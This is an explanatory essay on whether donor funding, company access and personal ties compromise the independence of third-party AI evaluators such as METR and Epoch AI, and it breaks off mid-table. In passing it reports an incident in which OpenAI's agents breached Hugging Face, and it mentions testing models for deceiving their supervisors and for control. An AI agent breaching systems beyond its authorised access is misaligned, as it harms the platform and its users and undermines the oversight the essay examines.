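# Keeping AI evaluators credible when their funders also back advocacy

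## Who evaluates AI systems, and what does it mean for an evaluator to be independent?

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test an AI company's systems or safety practices from outside the company and report what they find. They focus mostly on frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable systems. Evaluators look for abilities and tendencies that could do serious harm, such as skill at cyberattacks or a tendency to deceive the people who supervise the system. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and some are businesses. Several of the best known are nonprofits funded mainly by donations. One of these, METR, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of those agents.

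Some donors who support evaluators also fund advocacy, meaning work to bring about a particular policy, such as lobbying, campaigning and drafting bills. This overlap raises the question of whether the money changes what evaluators find, and the separate question of whether outsiders have good reason to believe that it doesn't. People often confuse the two, but they can have different answers because outsiders can mistake an honest evaluator for a compromised one, or the reverse.

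People in the field still use its terms loosely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Several of them work for evaluators, so they are describing their own field. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, describes several proposed arrangements: audits of particular uses of AI, private bodies that certify models, government approval before release, and embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside an AI company with access close to that of employees.

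### From access to published report

Anyone can test an AI product that is on sale, but a company may run its riskiest systems only internally, and it may have good reasons to keep details of its safeguards secret. Evaluators therefore ask for unreleased models, internal records and interviews with staff. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In return for access, the evaluator agrees to keep some information secret. METR's confidentiality policy (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and covers funding and relations with AI companies as well as technical material. Readers of an evaluator's report therefore see only part of what the evaluator knows, and cannot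 easily tell what was left out.

Next, someone chooses what to test. A small team might test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or whether it gives dangerous advice to teenagers, but may have the staff for only one. The findings will not include a harm that nobody tests for. CDT gives an example from a neighbouring field, a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

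Evaluators have even more choice in their methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists what they have to decide and should report: the data, the measure, the model's version and settings, and whether a formula, a person or another language model marks the answers. A tester who makes each request once imitates an ordinary user, while one who rephrases it hundreds of times imitates a determined attacker and will usually bring out worse behaviour. Both tests are legitimate, but they can give opposite impressions of the same model.

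Someone also has to choose the threshold, the score at which a result counts as worrying, and even then analysts can reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed it. ISED gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. If the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80%, one analyst could report that the model has crossed the threshold and another that the data do not establish this, and neither would be mistaken.

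Evaluators also choose how to word their results. "We found no conclusive evidence of a dangerous capability" and "we could not rule out a dangerous capability" may describe the same result but leave readers with different impressions. The company may see the draft before publication to correct errors and remove secrets. Brundage and colleagues want a procedure that allows factual corrections without giving the company a say over conclusions. They write that public information currently rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Finally, evaluators choose when to publish. A warning that appears a week before a model's release might delay it, but the same warning a week later would come too late to do so. A warning published in the week of a committee vote on a bill helps the bill's supporters.

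None of this requires anyone to falsify data. A sceptic could repeat the test, get the same numbers, and still not know whether a funder or a company had influenced the choices about the test and its results.

### Conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes Thompson's examples, which are a patient's welfare or the validity of research as the primary interest and financial gain as the secondary one. For an evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate account of the system under test. Secondary interests include the next grant, continued access to a company's models,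 a job offer, a friend's good opinion, or the success of a policy that the evaluator's backers favour. Most of these are respectable things to want, but they become a problem when they outweigh accuracy.

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, builds on Thompson and adds that a conflict is a set of circumstances that creates a risk, whether or not anyone gives in to it. People accused of a conflict often miss this point. Saying they were not influenced does not answer the charge, which does not imply that they were dishonest.

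The National Academies explain why people cannot simply examine researchers' motives or judge the work itself. Motives are nearly impossible to establish from outside, because research involves many small judgements and influence can operate without the researcher noticing. Most people who depend on the work cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Both points apply at least as strongly to AI evaluation, where much of the evidence is confidential.

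Conflict policies concentrate on money, which the National Academies justify on the grounds that money is easier to count and regulate than friendship or ambition, though not necessarily more corrupting. That focus fits a drug company well but is less suited to a shared funder, meaning a donor that pays for both an evaluator and advocacy groups working on the same subject. The evaluator's secondary interest is still financial, since it wants the grant renewed, but the donor may expect no profit from any finding and might instead welcome evidence that helps a campaign. Rules about donors also cannot address bias that comes from evaluators' own beliefs. People who chose this work because they already believed AI to be dangerous may read ambiguous results as signs of danger, whoever pays them.

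### Independence in fact and perceived independence

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, since the companies whose accounts they check also pay their fees. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out a two-part test in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. The first part is independence "in fact", meaning the auditor's actual objectivity. Because nobody can observe a state of mind, the second part is based on outward circumstances. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor, knowing all the relevant facts, would conclude that the auditor cannot judge impartially.

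The two parts are meant to keep audits objective and to give investors confidence that they are. The SEC considers these goals substantially overlapping but not identical. The rule quotes the US Supreme Court, which held that accurate accounts are not enough and that "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

Both ideas apply to AI evaluators. An evaluator has independence in fact when nobody with a stake in its findings sways them. It has perceived independence when a reasonable outsider who knows the arrangements believes that the findings are not swayed. The SEC was explicit that appearance does not mean whatever anyone might happen to think, so a rumour about an evaluator's donors does not by itself defeat perceived independence. Nor is perceived independence established by trust that lasts only because nobody has heard about a tie. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*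 (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The attacks show that some people distrust these evaluators, but they do not settle whether a well-informed and fair-minded person would.

That person is harder to imagine in AI than in accounting. Investors may disagree about a company's prospects, but nearly all of them want its accounts to be right. The audience for AI evaluations includes people who think the industry hides AI's dangers and people who think campaigners invent them, so two reasonable readers may worry about opposite biases when they see the same donor list.

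The word "perceived" can mislead when it describes a conflict of interest rather than independence. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, defines a conflict as "actual or perceived" in its *Conflict of Interest Policy*. The National Academies advise against that contrast because it suggests that a conflict is only an appearance until somebody misbehaves. In their view, a conflict is real as soon as the circumstances that create it exist.

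One common remedy is a firewall, a rule or structure that stops a funder from influencing what an evaluator studies, how it does so, who does the work, or what it publishes. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, rules out any money that would give a funder editorial control or put areas of inquiry off limits. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a different approach to payment. Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate, but it rejects any fee that depends on the outcome. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Rules like these block instructions and bargains, but they do less to stop an evaluator from catering to a funder's preferences, which it can often guess without being told.

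### Research, advice, testimony and lobbying

Besides running tests, evaluators publish research, advise officials, appear before legislatures and sometimes argue for rules. US tax law distinguishes between these activities more precisely than everyday language does. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* treats a message to a legislator as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. An appeal to the public is grass-roots lobbying if it does both and also encourages people to act, for instance by printing a senator's telephone number.

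Research can take a position and still count as research if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The Code of Federal Regulations gives examples involving pesticides. A project that collects only evidence of harm and supports a ban does not qualify, but a report that weighs costs against benefits and then calls for prompt regulation does. A balanced study that endorses a bill before the Senate and names the undecided senators also qualifies, unless it includes a line telling readers to write to them. In another example, a donor pays a professor for a study but takes no position and does not influence the content. The donor's restraint is in effect a firewall, and the professor's balanced book counts as research even though it argues against the pending bans.

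Most policy advice is not lobbying either. A group may give a legislative committee technical advice that the committee has requested in writing, or send an agency detailed proposals for carrying out an existing law. A witness who testifies at official request is generally not lobbying, but one who volunteers to testify against a pending bill is. Advocacy is a broader category than lobbying, so an open letter that demands slower AI development without addressing a particular bill can be advocacy but not lobbying.

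How much lobbying and campaigning an organisation may do depends on its tax status, according to Chung's (2025) report for the US Congress, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A 501(c)(3) charity, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, may not campaign for or against candidates, and lobbying may not form a substantial part of its work. Charities other than churches and private foundations can replace that vague lobbying standard with a numerical limit: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, with the total capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $1.5 million a year could therefore put $225,000 into lobbying without paying tax on it, and one that spends $17 million would reach the cap. Private foundations, which draw their money from few sources, generally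 pay a 20% tax on anything they spend on lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) social welfare group may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. When the Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by charities in 1983, it noted that an organisation could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and receive deductible gifts for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3).

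An evaluator can comply with all these rules and still have a conflict of interest. The rules concern what an organisation does with its money, so they do not stop a wealthy individual from funding both an evaluator and a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Suppose the group then circulates the evaluator's report and asks readers to write to Congress about a bill. Even if the report took a view on the bill, the evaluator's spending on the report would not be treated as lobbying without clear and convincing evidence, including evidence that the two organisations had cooperated. Tax filings are a poor way to identify shared donors, because charities report substantial donors to the tax authorities but, as Chung notes, the public generally does not learn who they are.

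### Four ties and their directions

Four kinds of ties often come up in arguments about evaluators. Each gives a reason to expect bias in some direction, but doesn't show that the bias occurs.

| Tie | What the evaluator may worry about | Expected push on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or access from the evaluated company | Losing the contract or the access | Lenient |
| A shared funder with advocacy groups | Disappointing a donor whose campaigns need evidence of danger | Alarming |
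| A funder's financial stake in an AI company | Lowering the value of the donor's holdings | Lenient towards that company |
| Staff or family ties | Harming a friend, a partner or a future employer | Either way |

Payment is the most familiar way an AI company can influence its evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators within Anthropic, and that Anthropic's announcement also said pooled or government funding would be better. Access to a company's models can have a similar influence, even without payment. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models, and its head, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed that access among the reasons why METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in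 *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes an invented evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing report will mean no further invitations.

A donor who funds both an AI evaluator and a campaign for regulation has a reason to favour alarming findings, because evidence of danger helps the campaign. But a donor who wants lasting rules also has a reason to want findings that survive hostile scrutiny, because an exposed exaggeration would hurt the campaign. Shared funding is therefore a weaker reason to expect a bias towards alarm than it first appears.

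Donors' financial stakes matter more as employees of AI companies grow rich. Transluce, for instance, received 32% of its 2025 revenue as unrestricted gifts from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cited an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The Next Web concluded that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that funding for this scrutiny would rise and fall with the companies' share prices.

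Friends at an AI company might make an evaluator more lenient, while friends in an advocacy group or a bitter departure from a former employer might make the evaluator harsher. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside. Gyges limits the comparison to METR staff who deal with Anthropic. This is consistent with the accounting rules, since the SEC's 2000 revision shifted the focus from every partner in the firm to people who can influence the audit.

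An evaluator can have both a shared funder and a funder with a financial stake, and one person can be both. For example, an evaluator's donor might have a fortune consisting of shares in one AI company and also pay for a campaign to regulate the industry. The campaign gives the evaluator a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI in general, and the shares give it a reason to understate that company's failings. A single report could do both, so the two pressures need not cancel out. Even if they did, opponents of regulation could cite the campaign, and critics of the company could cite the shares, as reasons to doubt the evaluator's independence.

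## Do AI evaluators and policy advocates share funders, and what do critics make of it?

Several AI evaluators share funders with advocacy groups, but some rely on those funders much more than others. The largest shared funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two smaller ones are the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs funds that pool their money.

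The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a widely signed 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, is a clear example on the advocacy side. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter series Inside the Black Box, reports that Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of the center's operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. A sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The essay's figure doesn't cover the Action Fund, so it isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for the campaign. The essay also reports that SFF ($150 million in grants since 2019) and Longview ($198 million towards reducing AI risk) tend to support the same organisations as Coefficient Giving.

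### What each evaluator receives

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and tests models, is the easiest evaluator to check because it lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. The figures below for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, come from *Who Funds the Watchdogs* and Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). METR's largest published sum is a gift from a funding collaborative hosted by TED, the conference organiser, as described in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

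| Evaluator | Funding on record | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving: $47.8 million in nine grants, June 2022 to October 2026. SFF: $646,000 in 2026. Jaan Tallinn: $600,000 in January 2025 | Paid and unpaid projects with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving: about $25 million in past grants, and a grant of $36 million that this total cannot include | Investigated an incident at OpenAI's request in 2026 |
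| METR | The Audacious Project: about $17 million, announced October 2024. Also Longview's pooled fund, donors advised by SFF, and others, without amounts | Free use of models, but no cash |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy, in Apollo's early days | Generally asks clients to pay a market rate |
| Transluce | Donations, including 32% of 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees | Some of its donors work at Anthropic |

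Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Nearly half of that came in a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026. Epoch AI says that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and that it seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also has a small stake in the industry it measures, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most.

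Income can change abruptly for an organisation that relies on a few large grants. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* offers several possible explanations, including a deliberate decision by a donor and the ordinary end of a grant cycle. Accounting may also play a part, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year a donor promises it. The fall shows that Redwood had almost no income besides large grants, but it is not evidence that a donor punished Redwood.

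The essay estimates that Coefficient Giving accounts for 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. That estimate is shaky, because the essay gives the same $336 million total for both AI safety grants since 2017 and grants to all causes since 2011. The broader claim that funding is concentrated is less controversial, and Coefficient Giving itself has argued in a post that the field needs more funders.

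### Does METR take Coefficient Giving's money?

METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its donors, though critics often treat it as dependent on Coefficient Giving. It lists the Audacious Project, Longview's pooled fund, donors advised by SFF, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and a number of individuals. The list ends with "many others", so an omission proves little by itself. But *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is generally critical of the field's funding, concludes that METR deliberately moved away from Coefficient Giving's money.

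METR's current budget does not include money from Coefficient Giving, but METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that received about $1.5 million from the same funder in 2022, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

The claim of a current link rests on a grant to RAND, a large US research institute. Gyges writes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects, but concedes this is a guess, that Coefficient Giving and RAND tacitly understood that METR would get the money. The grant entry reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists RAND as the recipient of $10 million over three years, from September 2025, for "its work on Canary".

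Canary is a joint project in which RAND and METR develop tests for dangerous capabilities. The Audacious Project raised about $38 million for it, and METR expected to receive about $17 million of that. RAND's *Canary* lists the Audacious Project as the main source of support, with more from RAND's discretionary research funds and from partners. RAND does its own testing under the project, so it had an obvious use for the $10 million. METR had also announced its share of the Audacious money eleven months before the Coefficient Giving grant.

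On this evidence, METR doesn't receive Coefficient Giving's money directly, and no published record shows RAND passing any of it on. METR does benefit indirectly, because Coefficient Giving helps pay for the other partner's half of a joint project. The Audacious Project and Longview's fund each have more than one donor, and METR's list doesn't show whether some of that money came from people who also give through Coefficient Giving.

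METR shares funders with other parts of the AI safety field even if Coefficient Giving is excluded, because the donor list on its website includes both SFF and Longview. That list is stronger evidence for critics than the RAND grant, and those who focus on the grant are relying on the weakest part of their case. They are also focusing on the wrong evaluator, since Epoch AI and Redwood have large, direct and well-documented grants from Coefficient Giving.

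### The donors' stakes in AI companies

Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic, and Good Ventures now reportedly holds the shares. The commentator Bass (2026) estimates that they are worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and says they make up most of the foundation's portfolio. If Bass's own estimate is even roughly right, the largest donor to AI safety research has a major financial stake in one AI company.

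Because a foundation holds the shares, Moskovitz can't spend the gains on himself, but a conflict of interest remains because the share price affects how much the foundation can give away. Bass concludes that the organisations it funds would put their own funding at risk by harming Anthropic. The sums weaken this argument. Epoch AI's grant of October 2026 equals about 0.3% of the stake that Bass reports, so Good Ventures could still pay for it many times over if the shares lost 90% of their value. An evaluator would have more reason to worry about displeasing the donor than about depleting its funds.

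Tallinn is in a similar position. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and he backs SFF, whose recommendations have brought money to METR and Epoch AI. He gets less attention than Moskovitz in the dispute over METR, although his connection to METR's funding is easier to document.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, links the donors to Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and joined its technical staff in January 2025. He was also once an unpaid adviser to METR, whose profile page *Holden Karnofsky* discloses the marriage and says that it gives him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but complains that no mechanism could guarantee that it had not. Coefficient Giving has a written conflict of interest policy, though no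 policy could provide such a guarantee.

AI wealth may soon fund much more philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that this is a modelled projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock-market listings. Only part of the money would go to AI safety, but Coefficient Giving expected to grant about $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, so even a small share of $40 billion would greatly increase evaluators' budgets. Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients.

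Evaluators differ on whether to accept gifts from AI companies' employees. Barnes once said that METR was open to them, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says that it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Transluce has taken such gifts, so it is more exposed than METR to the fortunes of Anthropic's staff, although critics have focused far more on METR.

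### How the dispute developed

The dispute was at first about policy advisers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics worried that one donor's view of AI risk was shaping federal policy through people who looked like neutral experts.

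RAND is relevant to both that argument and the later one about evaluators, because it advises governments and also tests AI systems through Canary. For a while, the evaluators themselves drew little criticism. They had small staffs and no official powers, and METR described its early work with companies as research collaborations.

In 2026 METR, which had mostly advised companies, became a candidate for a quasi-official role. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, METR and Redwood investigated the incident. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company host a team of embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

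Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies, as Curi reported that month, while others objected to the evaluators' links with effective altruism. The White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself, so it largely left the choice of evaluators to the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

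### The charge that donors sell both the alarm and the remedy

Critics on the American right argue that the same donors create public fear of AI and then fund the people who propose to manage it. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a cycle in which safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, philanthropic programmes subsidise journalists who cover them, and public fear strengthens the case for giving evaluators and regulators more power. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, compares this to the growth of the field that studied disinformation on social media. Bass makes a similar argument about the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that supports AI journalism, and describes its backers as "selling the problem, and then selling the solution".

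The argument doesn't require a conspiracy, because each organisation could do its job sincerely and still benefit from the others' work. Evaluators become more important as people become more frightened of AI, and Amodei's proposal would have given evaluators a place inside every frontier AI company. A donor who already believed AI was dangerous would probably fund researchers who agreed, and might never see evidence to the contrary.

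Funding records support the first part of this account, showing that Coefficient Giving pays for evaluators and has paid for advocacy groups that warn about AI. But health charities also fund research, public information and lobbying on the same disease, and most people don't conclude that the research is false. To show that the cycle inflates the danger, critics would need to find a result that the data don't support, or an evaluator with different donors that ran similar tests and reached calmer conclusions. Neither Bass nor the Foundation for Freedom Online does either.

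Some of the foundation's evidence has even less to do with the accuracy of evaluations. The foundation objects that METR's head has supported open borders, which has no obvious bearing on whether she can measure what an AI system can do. It also objects that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the US government, but federal funding is a different concern from the influence of private donors.

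METR says that it measures and leaves the campaigning to others. In AXRP's *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research, Barnes compared METR to people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn, rather than those who write angry letters or make undercover recordings. In 2025, she told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that METR would gladly answer questions such as whether a bill would reduce risk, but didn't campaign politically or try to hold companies to account.

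METR's evaluation work is not entirely separate from its policy work. METR helped develop the idea that companies should commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many companies adopted policies based on it. Barnes told AXRP that METR's evaluation work strongly influenced its views on which policies to recommend. This isn't lobbying, but it gives METR an interest in the success of a particular approach to AI safety, regardless of who funds it.

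The donors' choices have added to distrust on the right. Good Ventures decided that it was not a suitable funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy's staff said that they regularly recommended such projects to other donors and that good proposals were scarcer than money. But a conservative who looked only at Good Ventures' grants could still get the impression that the field had a political side.

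### The charge that evaluators belong to the industry

Other critics think evaluators are too close to AI companies, and therefore expect their findings to be too lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responded to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asked frontier AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between the forum's members, AI companies and charities, and repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three.

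One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University centre with effective altruist funding, and directed Longview's AI programme. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity with oil money funding an environmental evaluator.

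He anticipates the reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that legitimacy depends on how the arrangement looks as well as what it does. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in an assessment. In a follow-up essay he adds that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

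Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about perceived independence, and the connections he cites are relevant to it. But the map doesn't show how much each connection matters. A former adviser's old job and a large current grant both appear as links, although the grant gives far more reason for concern. He also offers no evidence about what reasonable outsiders conclude when they learn of these ties. He leaves that judgment to readers, but his comparison with oil companies makes them much more likely to doubt the evaluators' independence.

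Gyges makes a narrower case against METR as a check on Anthropic. METR told reporters that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR gets free access to models through tokens, the units in which companies sell model use, and Gyges values these in the millions of dollars. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

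Much of this is consistent with what METR has said about itself. In 2024 Barnes told AXRP that METR had no right to access, usually worked under confidentiality agreements, and couldn't report what it learned without a company's permission. She said nobody should regard METR as providing oversight. The October 2026 agreement improves on this by letting METR publish, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator and grants the access.

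Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's free tokens are in some tension with that condition, because METR uses large quantities of them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Buying tokens at full price would cost METR's donors a considerable amount. It would remove a benefit that looks like payment in kind, but it wouldn't give METR any right to test unreleased models.

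Personal ties raise a more immediate concern than donors do, because they can involve the people who carry out an evaluation. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That means the two roles didn't formally overlap, but it doesn't show when he and OpenAI first discussed the appointment. Companies and safety officials point out that the field has always been small and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to evaluate them. This is a good reason to employ such people, but not necessarily to have them evaluate a former employer or a spouse's new one.

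In response to the suspicion that Coefficient Giving protects AI companies, one of its staff has given examples of the organisation's employees and grantees criticising those companies in public. The examples are evidence against a general rule forbidding such criticism, but they can't show whether anyone held back a more damaging criticism.

### The charge that evaluation displaces regulation

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think that evaluators do too little to alarm the public. They argue that a dangerous test result matters only if somebody has to act on it, and that no law forbids companies outright from releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. They also know of no model that a company had to delay or withhold because of an outside evaluation. In their view, evaluations take money and talent away from the campaign to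 pass such a law.

These campaigners also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on outsiders, because development continues until one of them shows that a particular model is dangerous. If experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the campaigners think its developers should have to show it is safe before they continue. Evaluators are in a poor position to object because they need the companies' permission to do their work. When evaluators avoid the subject of extinction, some officials may conclude that it isn't urgent.

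Defenders of evaluation reply that relevant laws exist, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, even if they fall well short of what the campaigners want. They add that legislators find it easier to require tests that somebody already knows how to run. One defence draws on American drug regulation. In 1962, after a public scandal, Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, but it could give the job of enforcing this to an agency that earlier laws had built up.

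Evaluators don't generally present their work as a replacement for law. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that people were needed to hold companies to account and that METR wasn't filling that role. In an interview with Axios, Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, welcomed companies' voluntary transparency but said that relying on their goodwill wasn't enough. These statements weaken the claim that evaluators persuade officials to wait, but a politician who wants to avoid regulation could still cite voluntary evaluations as evidence that the problem is under control.

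Funding records can't show whether evaluation has displaced regulation, because that depends on what donors and staff would otherwise have done. They do show that some donors fund both evaluators and advocates, and they suggest that the two can compete for the same money. At least one prominent critic of evaluations advises an advocacy group and recommends it to donors as a better use of their funds. So sharing a donor doesn't necessarily give an evaluator and an advocacy group the same interests.

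### Evidence that donors influence the field

Most of the available evidence of funder influence concerns which projects receive money. In May 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, wrote that applicants faced "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million, so he had an obvious reason to be disappointed, but his description fits the funder's own account of its plans. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Coefficient Giving was moving towards "strategy-driven creation of new grantees", meaning it would identify gaps in the field, recruit founders and help start new organisations. A funder that does this can shape the evidence without reviewing any drafts, because it helps decide which questions researchers are paid to study.

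Moskovitz's concern for his reputation may have imposed a further limit. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, claims in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka says, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The episode's host calls it one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response. If Habryka is right, grantees would be under pressure to avoid embarrassing Moskovitz, which could discourage exaggerated warnings as easily as attacks on a company.

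SaferAI is a rare case where a funder's interests can be compared with an evaluator's published scores. Its main funder is Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and gives input on its rating method. SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, and Anthropic consistently comes first. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. That counts against the idea that Tallinn's funding leads to favorable scores, though a company may care more about ranking above its competitors than about its absolute score. SaferAI publishes its method, so someone with no ties to Anthropic could score the same companies and see whether Anthropic still came first.

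## Does the source of money change what research finds?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared the results of clinical trials with different funders, looking for a funding effect, a statistical association between who paid for a study and what it concludes. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, counts hundreds of these comparisons, which show that company-funded studies tend to favour the company's product. There is much less evidence about donors who have a cause but nothing to sell, and their position is closer to that of someone who funds both AI evaluators and advocacy.

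### Company-funded research

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the largest review of this evidence, carried out for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. It drew on 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 50% of the other studies had favourable results, 63.5% of the company-funded ones would.

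| What Lundh and colleagues compared | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
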